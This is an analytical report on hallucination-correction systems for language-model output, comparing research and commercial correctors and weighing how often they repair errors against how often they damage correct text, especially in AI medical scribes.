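When the source contains the right answer, correcting a wrong claim helps the reader more than deleting it. For example, if a summary gives the wrong year and the article gives the right one, changing the year keeps information that dropping the sentence would lose. But rewriting, unlike deleting, carries the risk that the model making the changes, called a corrector, will turn a correct statement into a wrong one.

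### Vectara's corrector

Vectara's *Correcting Hallucinations in Large Language Models* describes the Hallucination Correction Model, which receives the source documents and the draft, but not the user's question, and returns a revised draft. Vectara designed it to change only the unsupported parts and keep the draft's structure. Since it needs only those two texts, a developer can add it to any system that answers from documents.

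In one example, the source is a single line with the actress Angela Bassett's full name, date of birth and profession. Falcon-7B-Instruct, a small open model, wrote a draft that called her an American actress known for *Black Panther* and *A Star Is Born*. The corrector removed both films, neither of which the source mentions, and returned "Angela Evelyn Bassett is an American actress born on August 16, 1958." This is faithful to the source, but Bassett did appear in *Black Panther*, so the corrector removed a true statement along with a false one. It also added her date of birth, which the repair didn't require.

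Correcting a draft without the user's question can also cause problems. Falcon's draft about the film *Poseidon* described the plot, while the source gave only the budget and box-office takings. The corrected version reports the budget and takings, which is fine for a summary. If a user had asked what the film was about, the same text would be faithful to the source but would not answer the question.

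Sometimes the corrector changes too little. The source for the comedy *Easy A* lists the director, the writer and the cast. Falcon's draft added a made-up plot in which a student's boyfriend leaves her and she looks for love on a dating website. The corrector deleted the boyfriend but kept the website. According to Vectara, the model usually makes small edits, so it does poorly on drafts that are mostly invented.

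### Who judged the corrections

Vectara ran summaries by 15 language models through the corrector and scored them before and after with its own detector, HHEM. The share classified as faithful rose, and it rose most for the models that had hallucinated most. In a press release for the product version, Vectara (2025) claimed that the corrector reduces the hallucination rate of models with fewer than 7 billion parameters to below 1%, but didn't explain how it counted the remaining hallucinations.

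A low hallucination rate measured by HHEM is weak evidence, since most detectors had accuracies near 50% in the deliberately hard test by Bao and colleagues. If Vectara also used HHEM's scores to develop the corrector, the corrector may have learned to write text that scores well on HHEM whether or not it is correct, which was also the problem with DataTuner's evaluation.

Vectara's *HCMBench* describes a better test, in which HHEM, MiniCheck and a prompted Llama model vote on each corrected text. Text corrected by either version of the product scored well above the unedited drafts. HHEM alone can't decide the result, but all three judges are models and may miss the same errors.

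Vectara also measured how much the corrector changed, using one score for shared wording and another for similar meaning. Both were high for most models, so the corrector left most of the text alone. But these scores don't measure whether the changes were right. If the corrector changed a correct 50 to 500 in a long summary, both scores would stay close to their maximum. Vectara did not report how many correct statements the corrector made wrong.

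Some of the tests used planted errors, which Vectara itself describes as easier to detect. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), five detectors all had an F1 above 0.8 on a set of planted errors and below 0.7 on errors that models had made naturally. A corrector has to find an error before it can fix it, so its results on planted errors are probably inflated too.

### Correctors that look for evidence

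Vectara's corrector relies on documents supplied to it, while RARR (2022) retrieves its own. In RARR, a language model writes several questions about each sentence of a draft, searches the web for each question, and revises the text repeatedly as results come in. Li and Flanigan (2025) point out in *RAC* that this takes many searches, and that each revision builds on the last, so a mistake can carry over into later ones.

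FAVA (2024) uses a smaller model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 trained to correct errors. The model learned by undoing errors that ChatGPT had inserted into the training data on request. According to the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), FAVA also draws on retrieved documents and marks the exact passages that are wrong.

Li and Flanigan's own method, Retrieval Augmented Correction (RAC), searches only once, for the user's request as a whole. If the generator already had documents to work from, RAC reuses those:

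1. A language model splits the draft into claims.
2. It compares each claim with the documents and labels it true, false or not mentioned.
3. It rewrites the false claims and leaves the others as they are.
4. It revises the draft to match the new list of claims.

In one example, a draft biography of the South Korean actor Kang Ji-hwan stated that he started out in television dramas and films. RAC labelled this claim false and changed the text to state that he began in musical theatre and later moved to television. RAC keeps claims that the documents don't mention. Li and Flanigan tried deleting them, but early results were worse.

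The RAC paper reports tests on biographies, in which GPT-3.5 judged what share of the claims each person's Wikipedia page supported. It also reports results for earlier correctors run on the same drafts and documents. One of these, EVER, searches several times for every sentence. The last column shows the time taken relative to writing an uncorrected draft.

| Corrector | GPT-3.5, from memory | GPT-3.5, with documents | GPT-4o, from memory | GPT-4o, with documents | Time |
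|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.9% | 93.4% | 90.6% | 92.7% | 1× |
| RARR | 79.6% | 85.5% | 91.1% | 92.6% | 70× |
| EVER | 93.3% | 93.7% | 94.7% | 96.5% | 98× |
| RAC | 88.2% | 93.7% | 94.7% | 92.9% | 3.9× |

RARR made GPT-3.5's best drafts clearly worse. Li and Flanigan ran RARR, a competing method, with a different search engine, so the result may be somewhat unfair to it, but it shows that a corrector can do net harm. RAC did not make drafts worse in any column of the results, though its gains on drafts written with documents are within the margin of error. EVER was at least as accurate as RAC in every column but took about 25 times as long.

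Small models did better when given the documents before writing than when their text was corrected afterwards. Llama 3 8B rose from 51.1% to 91.0% with documents, 82.6% with correction alone, and 92.1% with both. GPT-4o, however, did better with correction (94.7%) than with documents (92.7%).

One of the two researchers then checked 100 of GPT-4o's corrected answers to TruthfulQA questions in a blind review and found problems in ten. Four had bad evidence, two had a wrong verdict on a claim, two still had an error that RAC should have fixed, one had a badly extracted claim, and one had a new error. The researchers call new errors surprisingly rare, but RAC raised GPT-4o's accuracy on these questions by only 0.1 to 1.3 points, depending on the measure, so one new error per hundred answers is not small compared with the gain.

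A corrector with no evidence can often remove a wrong answer without being able to supply the right one. In *HalluClean*, Zhao and Zhang (2026) had GPT-3.5 check and revise text by reasoning alone. On questions without a source, revision reduced hallucinations by 72.5%, as judged by GPT-4o-mini, but only 25.5% of the flawed answers became close to the reference answer. On summaries, where GPT-3.5 could read the document, the two figures were 59.5% and 59.0%. The comparison is rough because closeness was measured with a similarity score, and a long summary with one wrong name would still count as close.

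### When correction does more good than harm

As before, $p$ is the share of claims that are wrong, $c$ the catch rate and $f$ the false-rejection rate. For a corrector, we also need $r$, the share of caught errors that it repairs, and $d$, the share of wrongly flagged claims that it damages.

Out of all claims, a share $pc$ is wrong and flagged, so the corrector removes $pcr$ errors. A share $(1-p)f$ is correct but flagged, so it adds $(1-p)fd$ errors. Correction therefore reduces the number of errors only if

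$$p\,c\,r \;>\; (1-p)\,f\,d .$$

Take the Italian citation filter, with $c = 93.5\%$ and $f = 3\%$, and suppose that a corrector repairs 80% of the errors it receives. In the original test, where 11.7% of citations were wrong, correction would help even if the corrector ruined every valid citation it was given. If only 1% are wrong, the break-even point is

$$d = \frac{0.01 \times 0.935 \times 0.80}{0.99 \times 0.03} \approx 25\% .$$

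At 0.1% wrong, it is 2.5%. As generators improve, a corrector has to become much more careful just to avoid making things worse.

The table compares correction with deletion for 10,000 citations, of which 100 are wrong. The filter flags 94 of the wrong ones and 297 of the correct ones.

| Action on flagged citations | Correct citations released | Wrong citations released | Citations missing |
|---|---|---|---|
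| None | 9,900 | 100 | 0 |
| Delete | 9,603 | 6 | 391 |
| Correct, $d$ = 5% | 9,960 | 40 | 0 |
| Correct, $d$ = 25% | 9,901 | 99 | 0 |
| Correct, $d$ = 40% | 9,856 | 144 | 0 |

Deletion leaves the fewest errors. Even a corrector that never damaged a correct citation would leave 25, because it fails to repair a fifth of the errors it receives. But deletion loses 297 correct citations. With $d$ at 5%, correction is the better choice unless a wrong citation does more than about ten times as much harm as a correct one does good. With $d$ at 25%, that threshold drops to about three times.

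The condition assumes that a new error is no more harmful than an old one. This may understate the harm of new errors, because readers will probably trust the text more if they know a corrector has checked it. If a new error does twice the harm, the break-even value of $d$ at 1% prevalence falls from 25% to 13%.

The same condition explains why Li and Flanigan found that labelling claims before correcting them helped when the generator had documents, but usually hurt when it wrote from memory. Without the labels, the corrector works on every claim, so $c$ and $f$ are both 100%. About half of Llama 2's claims from memory were wrong. With $r$ at 80%, correcting everything reduces errors unless it damages more than 84% of the correct claims. When GPT-3.5 had documents, only 6.6% of its claims were wrong, so the limit falls to under 6%.

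An operator can estimate $d$ by running the corrector on flagged claims that people have confirmed as correct and counting how many come out wrong. Neither Vectara nor Li and Flanigan report this number, although the decision to use a corrector can depend on it.

### Correction at Microsoft

Microsoft offers correction as an option in Azure AI Content Safety, a cloud service that checks the output of language models. *Correction capability helps revise ungrounded content and hallucinations* (katelynrothney, 2024), a post on the company's blog, explains the steps. When the detector flags a sentence, the service uses a language model to compare it with the source. If the source contains related content, the model rewrites the sentence to match. If it doesn't, the service may delete the sentence. This happens before the user receives the answer.

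Microsoft's documentation page *Groundedness detection* still lists correction as a preview feature and English as the only supported language. Most of its examples are simple swaps, such as changing the date of the Battle of Hastings from 1065 to 1066. In another, the patient is Kevin in the summary and Jane in the source, so the service changes the name to Jane. This edit is correct if the source is the right patient's record, but if the system had retrieved another patient's record by mistake, it would put a wrong name into a correct summary.

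A third example shows how a correction can lose a qualification. A user asks for the current interest rate, and the draft answer is 5%. The source reads "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%," and the correction model changes the answer to "The interest rate is 4.5%." The number now matches the source, but without the date, the reader has no clue that the rate may be outdated. A detector that looks for unsupported statements could easily miss this, since the corrected sentence adds nothing to the source.

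Microsoft stressed that its correction feature doesn't guarantee perfect results, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils AI hallucination 'correction' tool*. Microsoft's documentation doesn't state how often the rewriting succeeds.

*Exposing the Limitations of Azure Groundedness Service in Detecting Hallucinations*, an outside test by Shelf, a company that sells knowledge-management software, covers only the detector. Shelf took 1,000 questions with correct answers and shuffled the answers to 250 of them. Azure flagged 88 of the 250 shuffled answers (35%) and 33 of the 750 others (4.4%). The test may be too harsh, because Shelf mentions giving the service the answer and the passage but not the question, and a bare name or number is wrong only as an answer to a particular question. If the two rates are right, though, and only 1% of answers are wrong, a corrector that repairs 80% of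 caught errors would have to damage fewer than about 6% of the wrongly flagged answers to fix more answers than it damages.

In *Developing a Reliable, Fast, General-Purpose Hallucination Detection and Mitigation Service*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe a Microsoft service that combines three small detectors and has GPT-4 rewrite whatever they flag. The researchers don't say whether this is the Azure feature. The detectors flagged 25 of 630 bullet points from summaries. A human labeller found that 15 of the flags were right and that GPT-4 had repaired 10 of those 15.

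They don't report what happened to the 10 bullet points that were fine to begin with. But GPT-4 made 10 repairs, so it would have had to damage all 10 of those just to break even. It therefore almost certainly reduced the number of errors, though the sample is so small that $r$ could be anywhere from about 40% to 90%.

In live use, the service at first blocked every flagged output, 3.2% of the total. Having GPT-4 rewrite them cut the blocked share to 0.58%, so about four fifths of the flagged outputs got through. That is higher than the two-thirds success rate the human labeller found, and GPT-4's own checks of live traffic showed only that the rate was "above 50%". Some of the outputs that got through had been flagged wrongly, but others probably still contained errors.

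Wang and colleagues also compared two instructions for the rewriting. One asked for a full analysis and a complete rewrite, and it fixed 66.0% of hallucinations as judged by GPT-4. The other asked for changes only to the faulty sentences, and it fixed 44.7%. They preferred the second, which produced less than a quarter as much output. Smaller edits should also damage less of the correct text.

### Revising until the detector finds nothing

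If one round of correction leaves errors, a system can check the result and revise it again. Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues tested this in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (May 2026). Llama 3.1 8B summarised hospital notes for patients, and a detector tagged doubtful passages. Llama then revised the summary, and the cycle repeated until the detector found nothing or the system reached a round limit.

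The instructions tell the model to keep a passage the detector tagged, removing only the tags, if the passage turns out to be accurate. This is a sensible way to lower $d$, but a model that is overconfident in its own text may also keep real errors, which lowers $r$.

Clinicians counted the errors without knowing which system had written each summary. Two of them marked every summary and settled any disagreements. Their counts are much better evidence than a score from another model. The team tried two detectors: MedCat, which matches medical terms in the note and the summary, and a prompted language model they call MedAlign.

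| Method | Contradicts the note | Not supported by the note | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 8 | 21 | 29 |
| Revision without a detector | 2 | 29 | 31 |
| Revision guided by MedCat | 1 | 24 | 25 |
| Revision guided by MedAlign | 5 | 17 | 22 |

Revision without a detector removed most of the contradictions but added more unsupported statements than it removed. Unsupported statements about medication rose from one to six, and unsupported numbers from none to three. The likely reason is that the model was also instructed to add important information missing from the draft, such as medications and test results. However, the clinicians rated the revised summaries as more relevant.

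The detectors helped, but the counts are small enough that chance could explain a difference of seven errors. Stopping when the detector finds nothing also selects for mistakes it can't find, as retrying does.

Seethakantha and colleagues then trained the generator to prefer the revised versions over the first drafts. The trained model made 15 errors without any revision step, the largest improvement in the study, and it adds no delay for the user. It still made eight contradictions, as many as the original, so the entire gain came from fewer unsupported statements.

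### Rewriting or deleting

A corrector is most likely to succeed when the source contradicts the draft, because the source then contains the right value. When the source doesn't cover the subject, the corrector has no right value to use. It can delete the claim, leave it in, or replace it with something else from the source, as Vectara's corrector did with Bassett's date of birth. HaluGate already labels flagged passages as contradicted or unsupported, so a filter could rewrite the contradicted ones and delete the unsupported ones, which is close to Azure's rule.

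Microsoft's blog post argues that deleting passages can leave the text incoherent. Deletion can also remove claims that are true but unsupported, which may be why Li and Flanigan got better results by keeping claims that the documents didn't mention. Keeping such claims makes sense for a general biography, where the documents cover only part of what is known, but less so for a summary, which should contain nothing that isn't in the source.

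Another option is to let a person decide whether to accept each correction. According to *Hallucination correction*, Vectara's product returns the corrected text with a description of each change and the reason for it. A developer can therefore show the corrections as suggestions on the original draft instead of applying them automatically. A reader who checks the source can then reject bad edits, which lowers $d$, but checking takes time. When errors are rare, most suggestions may concern text that was already correct, and a reader who has dismissed many of those may stop checking carefully.

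## Clinical notes: detection and correction in products used by doctors

An AI scribe records a medical consultation, transcribes it and drafts the note, which the doctor then edits and signs. Two companies that sell scribes, TORTUS in the UK and Abridge in the US, have described filters that correct the draft before the doctor reads it. Most of the published evidence on how well these filters work comes from the companies themselves.

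### TORTUS: delete or rewrite, then check again

In an example from TORTUS's *Hardening The Shell*, a patient mentions taking paracetamol "when needed" for headaches, and the draft note states that the patient takes 500 mg twice daily. The scribe made up the dose and the frequency, and another doctor might change a treatment because of them.

TORTUS's filter, The Shell, uses a set of detectors, which the company calls verifiers, to find sentences or short passages in the note that the consultation doesn't support. The Shell then proposes deleting or rewriting each passage, and runs the same verifiers on the change before accepting it.

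Clinics can choose between three modes. Simple mode is the fastest because it only deletes passages. Dynamic mode also rewrites them, but only up to a fixed number per note, to limit the delay. Complete mode rewrites most thoroughly. For the patient with headaches, deleting the whole sentence would remove the note's only mention of paracetamol, while a good rewrite would restore "when needed".

TORTUS's own results don't support its promise that in every mode "no unsupported content makes it into the final note", since some notes still failed the verifiers after correction.

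### Abridge: five grades of support

Abridge's *The Science of Confabulation Elimination*, a white paper from August 2025, describes a detector that the company trained on more than 50,000 examples from public hallucination datasets and from medical conversations, records and notes. The detector grades how well the transcript supports each claim and writes out its reasoning. A second system uses the claim and the reasoning to decide whether to correct the claim, delete it or leave it unchanged. The doctor who saw the patient reviews the result.

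In Abridge's main example, a patient says they have taken something for depression for about two years, "Prozac I think", and a moment later corrects this to Lexapro. The draft note lists Prozac. A detector that needs only one supporting line, like the entailment models that Falke and colleagues tried, could easily accept the draft, because the patient did say Prozac. Abridge's detector takes the later line into account, and the corrector changes the drug to Lexapro.

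The white paper sorts claims into five grades. In the table, the examples for the third and fourth grades are invented.

| Grade | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Directly supported | The transcript states it | The patient takes Lexapro |
| Reasonable inference | Most clinicians would infer the same | "Diabetes", when the conversation covers only metformin and blood-sugar tests |
| Questionable inference | Plausible, but so are other readings | "Lexapro is working well", when the patient only asked for a refill |
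| Unmentioned | Nothing in the transcript suggests it | A penicillin allergy that nobody discussed |
| Contradiction | The transcript conflicts with it | "Denies chest pain", when the patient reported chest pain |

Abridge separately grades the severity of an unsupported claim as minimal, moderate or major, according to the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. A slightly wrong dose can be major because it affects treatment and is hard to spot.

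The filter must still either act on each claim or leave it alone, so someone has to choose which grades of support it accepts. Accepting only direct support would delete "diabetes" from the metformin note, which most doctors would want to keep, but accepting reasonable inferences will occasionally let through a wrong one. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), doctors at the University of California, Davis, reported a draft that wrongly stated that a patient had diabetes, an error rated 4 on a severity scale from 0 to 5. A sensible policy would require stronger support for claims that could do more harm, but Abridge doesn't specify which grades it accepts.

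### A catch rate without a false-rejection rate

Abridge reports that its system caught 97% of unsupported claims on an internal benchmark of more than 10,000 realistic encounters, compared with 82% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Elsewhere, Abridge describes its technology as six times more likely to find and fix hallucinations than standard models. On the benchmark, its system was about 1.2 times as likely as GPT-4o to find them. Six is the ratio of the miss rates, which were 18% for GPT-4o and 3% for Abridge.

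The benchmark includes planted errors, which probably inflates both catch rates. GPT-4o is also an old baseline, and Abridge now advertises results with GPT-5.5.

More importantly, Abridge gives no false-rejection rate. If 1.5% of claims are wrong and the detector also flags 1% of correct ones, 60% of its flags are right. If it flags 5% of correct ones, only 23% are right. The corrector then has to recognise the rest as false alarms, or it will edit or delete correct text. Abridge doesn't report how often the corrector dismisses a flag, or how often it is wrong to do so.

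Independent studies have assessed Abridge's notes as a whole, without testing the filter separately. According to the review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, one study of 710 emergency visits found that the notes were about as good as human scribes' notes for adults but worse for children. In a trial with 18 emergency doctors, Abridge scored 36.5 on a quality scale, compared with 39 for a rival product, DAX.

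### TORTUS's test on live consultations

TORTUS ran The Shell in the background on real consultations, without changing the notes that doctors received. In more than 150,000 of these, the verifiers had flagged at least one error, for a total of 193,410. TORTUS reports that The Shell removed 92.7% of the errors and cleared every flag in 81% of the affected notes. The share of all notes that counted as error-free rose from about a third to 86%. (TORTUS's *MHRA AI Airlock Phase 2 Report* dates the test to September to December 2025 and puts the number of consultations at over 130,000.)

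These figures are inconsistent. If 7.3% of the errors remained, about 14,100 were left. But if 19% of 150,000 notes still had at least one flag, at least 28,500 errors must have remained. The rewriting may have added errors not included in the first figure, or the two figures may come from different sets of notes. TORTUS doesn't explain the difference.

A more basic problem is that the same verifiers found the errors, approved the changes and produced the final score, so errors they can't detect are missing from the counts both before and after correction. DataTuner's classifier exaggerated its own benefit in a similar way, but that was in the laboratory, and this score describes software for real patients.

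For example, if the verifiers detect only 80% of errors and everything they flag is an error, the true reduction is $0.80 \times 92.7\% \approx 74\%$.

| Share of errors the verifiers detect | Errors before | Errors after | True reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 193,410 | 14,100 | 92.7% |
| 80% | 241,800 | 62,500 | 74% |
| 60% | 322,400 | 143,100 | 56% |

At 80%, more than four times as many errors remain as the published reduction implies. If the missed errors were spread randomly across the notes, about 70% of notes would be error-free after correction, compared with the 86% that TORTUS reports. TORTUS acknowledges that its verifiers don't reliably detect subtler problems, such as wrong timing, contradictions within a note and missing context.

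False alarms inflate the result too, because deleting a correct sentence counts as removing a hallucination. The verifiers may flag a lot of acceptable text. They flagged about two thirds of notes, whereas the doctors in Taylor and colleagues' study found made-up information in 11.5%. That is a big difference, even allowing for the notes' different settings and the errors the doctors surely missed.

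The number of errors a system reports also depends on how it splits text into claims. In *FACTEHR* (Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2024), four language models split the same clinical notes into single claims, and some produced 2.6 times as many claims per sentence as others. One inaccurate sentence could therefore count as one error or several.

TORTUS could settle most of this by having doctors label a random sample of notes during the test, including notes that the verifiers had passed. This would give both a catch rate and a false-rejection rate. The company's policy of not storing notes or transcripts protects patients, but it makes this check hard to do afterwards.

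TORTUS also compared its notes with those of three competitors on 50 general practice consultations. It counted 86% of its own notes as free of hallucinations, against 74% for Tandem, 66% for Heidi and 36% for Nabla. Its lead over Tandem is six notes. TORTUS says it used consistent criteria but does not say who or what applied them. If the verifiers applied them, the comparison favours TORTUS for the same reason as before.

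### VeriFact: a detector checked against clinicians

In *VeriFact*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) at Stanford compared a detector's verdicts with those of clinicians, which TORTUS's test did not do. VeriFact checks text against the patient's electronic health record instead of a transcript. It splits the text into statements, retrieves up to 50 related facts from the record for each one, and uses the open language model Llama 3.1 70B to check whether those facts support the statement.

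In one case, an AI-written summary gave worsening septic shock as the reason a patient was put on a breathing tube. According to the nursing notes, the tube was for a procedure, so VeriFact marked the statement as not supported.

The test used summaries of hospital stays for 100 patients, some written by doctors and some by a language model. Three clinicians labelled each of 13,290 statements. On the AI-written summaries, VeriFact matched the clinicians' majority label for up to 92.7% of sentences. The figure is 93.2% in the later version in the journal *NEJM AI*, according to HLTH's *Stanford’s VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026). The highest agreement between clinicians was 88.5%. Chung and colleagues take this to suggest that VeriFact is better at the task than the average clinician.

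 However, the 92.7% is for whole sentences and the 88.5% is for single claims, on which VeriFact managed 88.8%. VeriFact also had to match a majority vote, while the clinicians had to match each other, so a mistake by either of two people counted as a disagreement. If two clinicians are each right with probability $q$ and make independent mistakes, they agree on a yes-or-no question with probability

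$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 .$$

Agreement of 88.5% then implies that each clinician is right about 94% of the time. By this rough estimate, VeriFact is about as accurate as one clinician on sentences (93% against 92%) and less accurate on single claims (89% against 94%).

A checker that passed every statement could also score well here. If VeriFact was right that 27 of the 30 statements in the breathing tube summary were supported, such a checker would have scored 90% on it.

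The three clinicians often disagreed about errors. For statements that at least one of them marked "not supported", pairs of clinicians agreed only 31% to 34% of the time. If two clinicians agree and the third does not, one of the three pairs agrees, or 33%, so all three can rarely have chosen "not supported" for the same statement. A company that wants to measure what share of errors its filter catches will need several doctors to review each note and a way to settle their disagreements.

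Like any filter that relies on a source, VeriFact accepts mistakes already in the record. It also did worse on summaries written by doctors, who had information from the bedside that wasn't in the record. With the two negative labels merged, it matched the clinicians on about 79% of statements. Chung and colleagues warn that its accuracy may fall in the same way once a doctor has edited an AI draft, which is a reason to run such a filter before the doctor's edits. The evidence is also narrow. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) point out in *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* that all the records come from one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012.

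### What the notes leave out

VeriFact can't detect omissions, and neither can any filter that only checks the statements in a note. Omissions are at least as common as made-up statements. In the Davis study, 31 doctors assessed 356 drafts from a scribe they used in July and August 2024. Taylor and colleagues report omissions in 18% of the drafts, made-up information in 11.5%, and real information that the scribe misattributed or wrongly included in 9.3%. In 5.3% of drafts, the doctors rated at least one error as a potentially serious risk to the patient.

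TORTUS's own research supports this. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had clinicians check AI-written notes by hand. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, they found that 1.47% of 12,999 sentences were hallucinated and that 44% of those were serious, which is about 84 sentences. TORTUS reports that the notes also omitted 1,712 of the 49,590 transcript sentences and that 286 of these omissions were major, more than three times the number of serious hallucinations.

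A filter that deletes a correct statement by mistake creates an omission. Deleting a wrong statement may also remove something the next doctor needs, such as the fact that the patient takes an antidepressant. In both cases, the share of supported statements goes up. X-on, which sells TORTUS's scribe to British general practices, says TORTUS also tracks how much of the consultation the note captures. But TORTUS's account of the test doesn't include this figure, so readers can't judge how much The Shell removed along with the errors.

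Public buyers and researchers have found both kinds of error in products on the market. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes how the province tested scribes on two simulated consultations before approving 20 vendors. Nine of the 20 systems made things up, such as a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one test. Accuracy counted for 4% of a vendor's score, and a vendor could get zero for it and still win approval. The test was small, but the vendors generated their notes offline and could have submitted the best of several attempts, so ordinary performance might be worse.

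A Veterans Health Administration study compared notes written by 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians from recordings of five simulated visits. Raters who didn't know the source of each note scored the human notes higher for all five visits, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026) reports a gap of up to 23 points on a 50-point scale. Some recordings were deliberately difficult, with accents in two, background noise in one and masks in another, according to NEJM Clinician.

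Results are better in some settings. Starting in August 2025, 11 doctors at Stanford tried a system that drafts hospital discharge summaries. Hallucinations were rare and the doctors generally rated the summaries as low risk, though they reported omissions, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries*.

None of these studies tested the same scribe with and without its filter, so they can't show how much a filter helps. They are still a useful check on the companies' claims because they assess the notes that doctors receive.

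### Do doctors catch the remaining errors?

Both companies rely on the doctor to catch what the filter misses. The best direct evidence concerns replies to patients' messages, which are shorter than notes. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without edits, and 13 to 15 of them failed to deal properly with the errors, according to epocrates. Yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe. Medical Economics reports that all but one of the 20 sent at least one reply with an error.

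Editing doesn't reliably remove errors from longer documents either. At NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, residents edited hospital-stay summaries drafted by either a doctor or a language model. Senior doctors then found more inaccuracies in the summaries the model had drafted. *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, in Becker's Hospital Review, links this to automation bias, the tendency to trust polished machine output and overlook its mistakes.

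In the Davis study, doctors left 14.9% of 960 notes unedited. This is limited evidence of careless checking, because many of those notes may have needed no changes. The doctors who assessed drafts had no concerns about 68% of them. But the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one doctor to 69.3% for another, so the amount of editing depends heavily on the doctor.

Whether a filter makes doctors check less is an open question. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no direct test of whether generative models increase automation bias. The closest experiment it cites gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings for mammograms, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For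 the least experienced, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. A filter that removes the obvious errors could build trust in a similar way, though reading a mammogram differs from checking a note about a patient one has just seen. X-on promotes The Shell partly by saying that doctors will spend less time looking for mistakes.

We can roughly estimate where the danger lies by considering 1,000 drafts with the error rates from the Davis study. We assume that doctors fix 30% of the affected notes, close to the rate in the message simulation, and that a filter fixes 74% of the notes with made-up information.

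| | Notes with made-up information | Notes with an omission |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | 115 | 180 |
| Doctor checks, no filter | 81 | 126 |
| Filter, then the doctor checks as before | 21 | 126 |
| Filter, and the doctor stops checking | 30 | 180 |

Even if doctors stopped checking altogether, the filter would leave far less made-up information than doctors leave when they check without it. But 54 more notes would have an omission, which cancels out the 51 fewer with made-up information. The actual result could be worse, because the calculation assumes that the filter deletes nothing important and that the errors it misses are as easy to spot as the ones it fixes.

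The Auditor General of Ontario found that the software didn't require doctors to confirm they had reviewed a note, and recommended that it should. A confirmation step would remind them to review it, though they could click it without reading the note. Abridge and NYU Langone link statements in the draft to the evidence behind them, which makes each one quicker to check. An omission has no link, so to find one the doctor still has to remember the visit or go back to the transcript.
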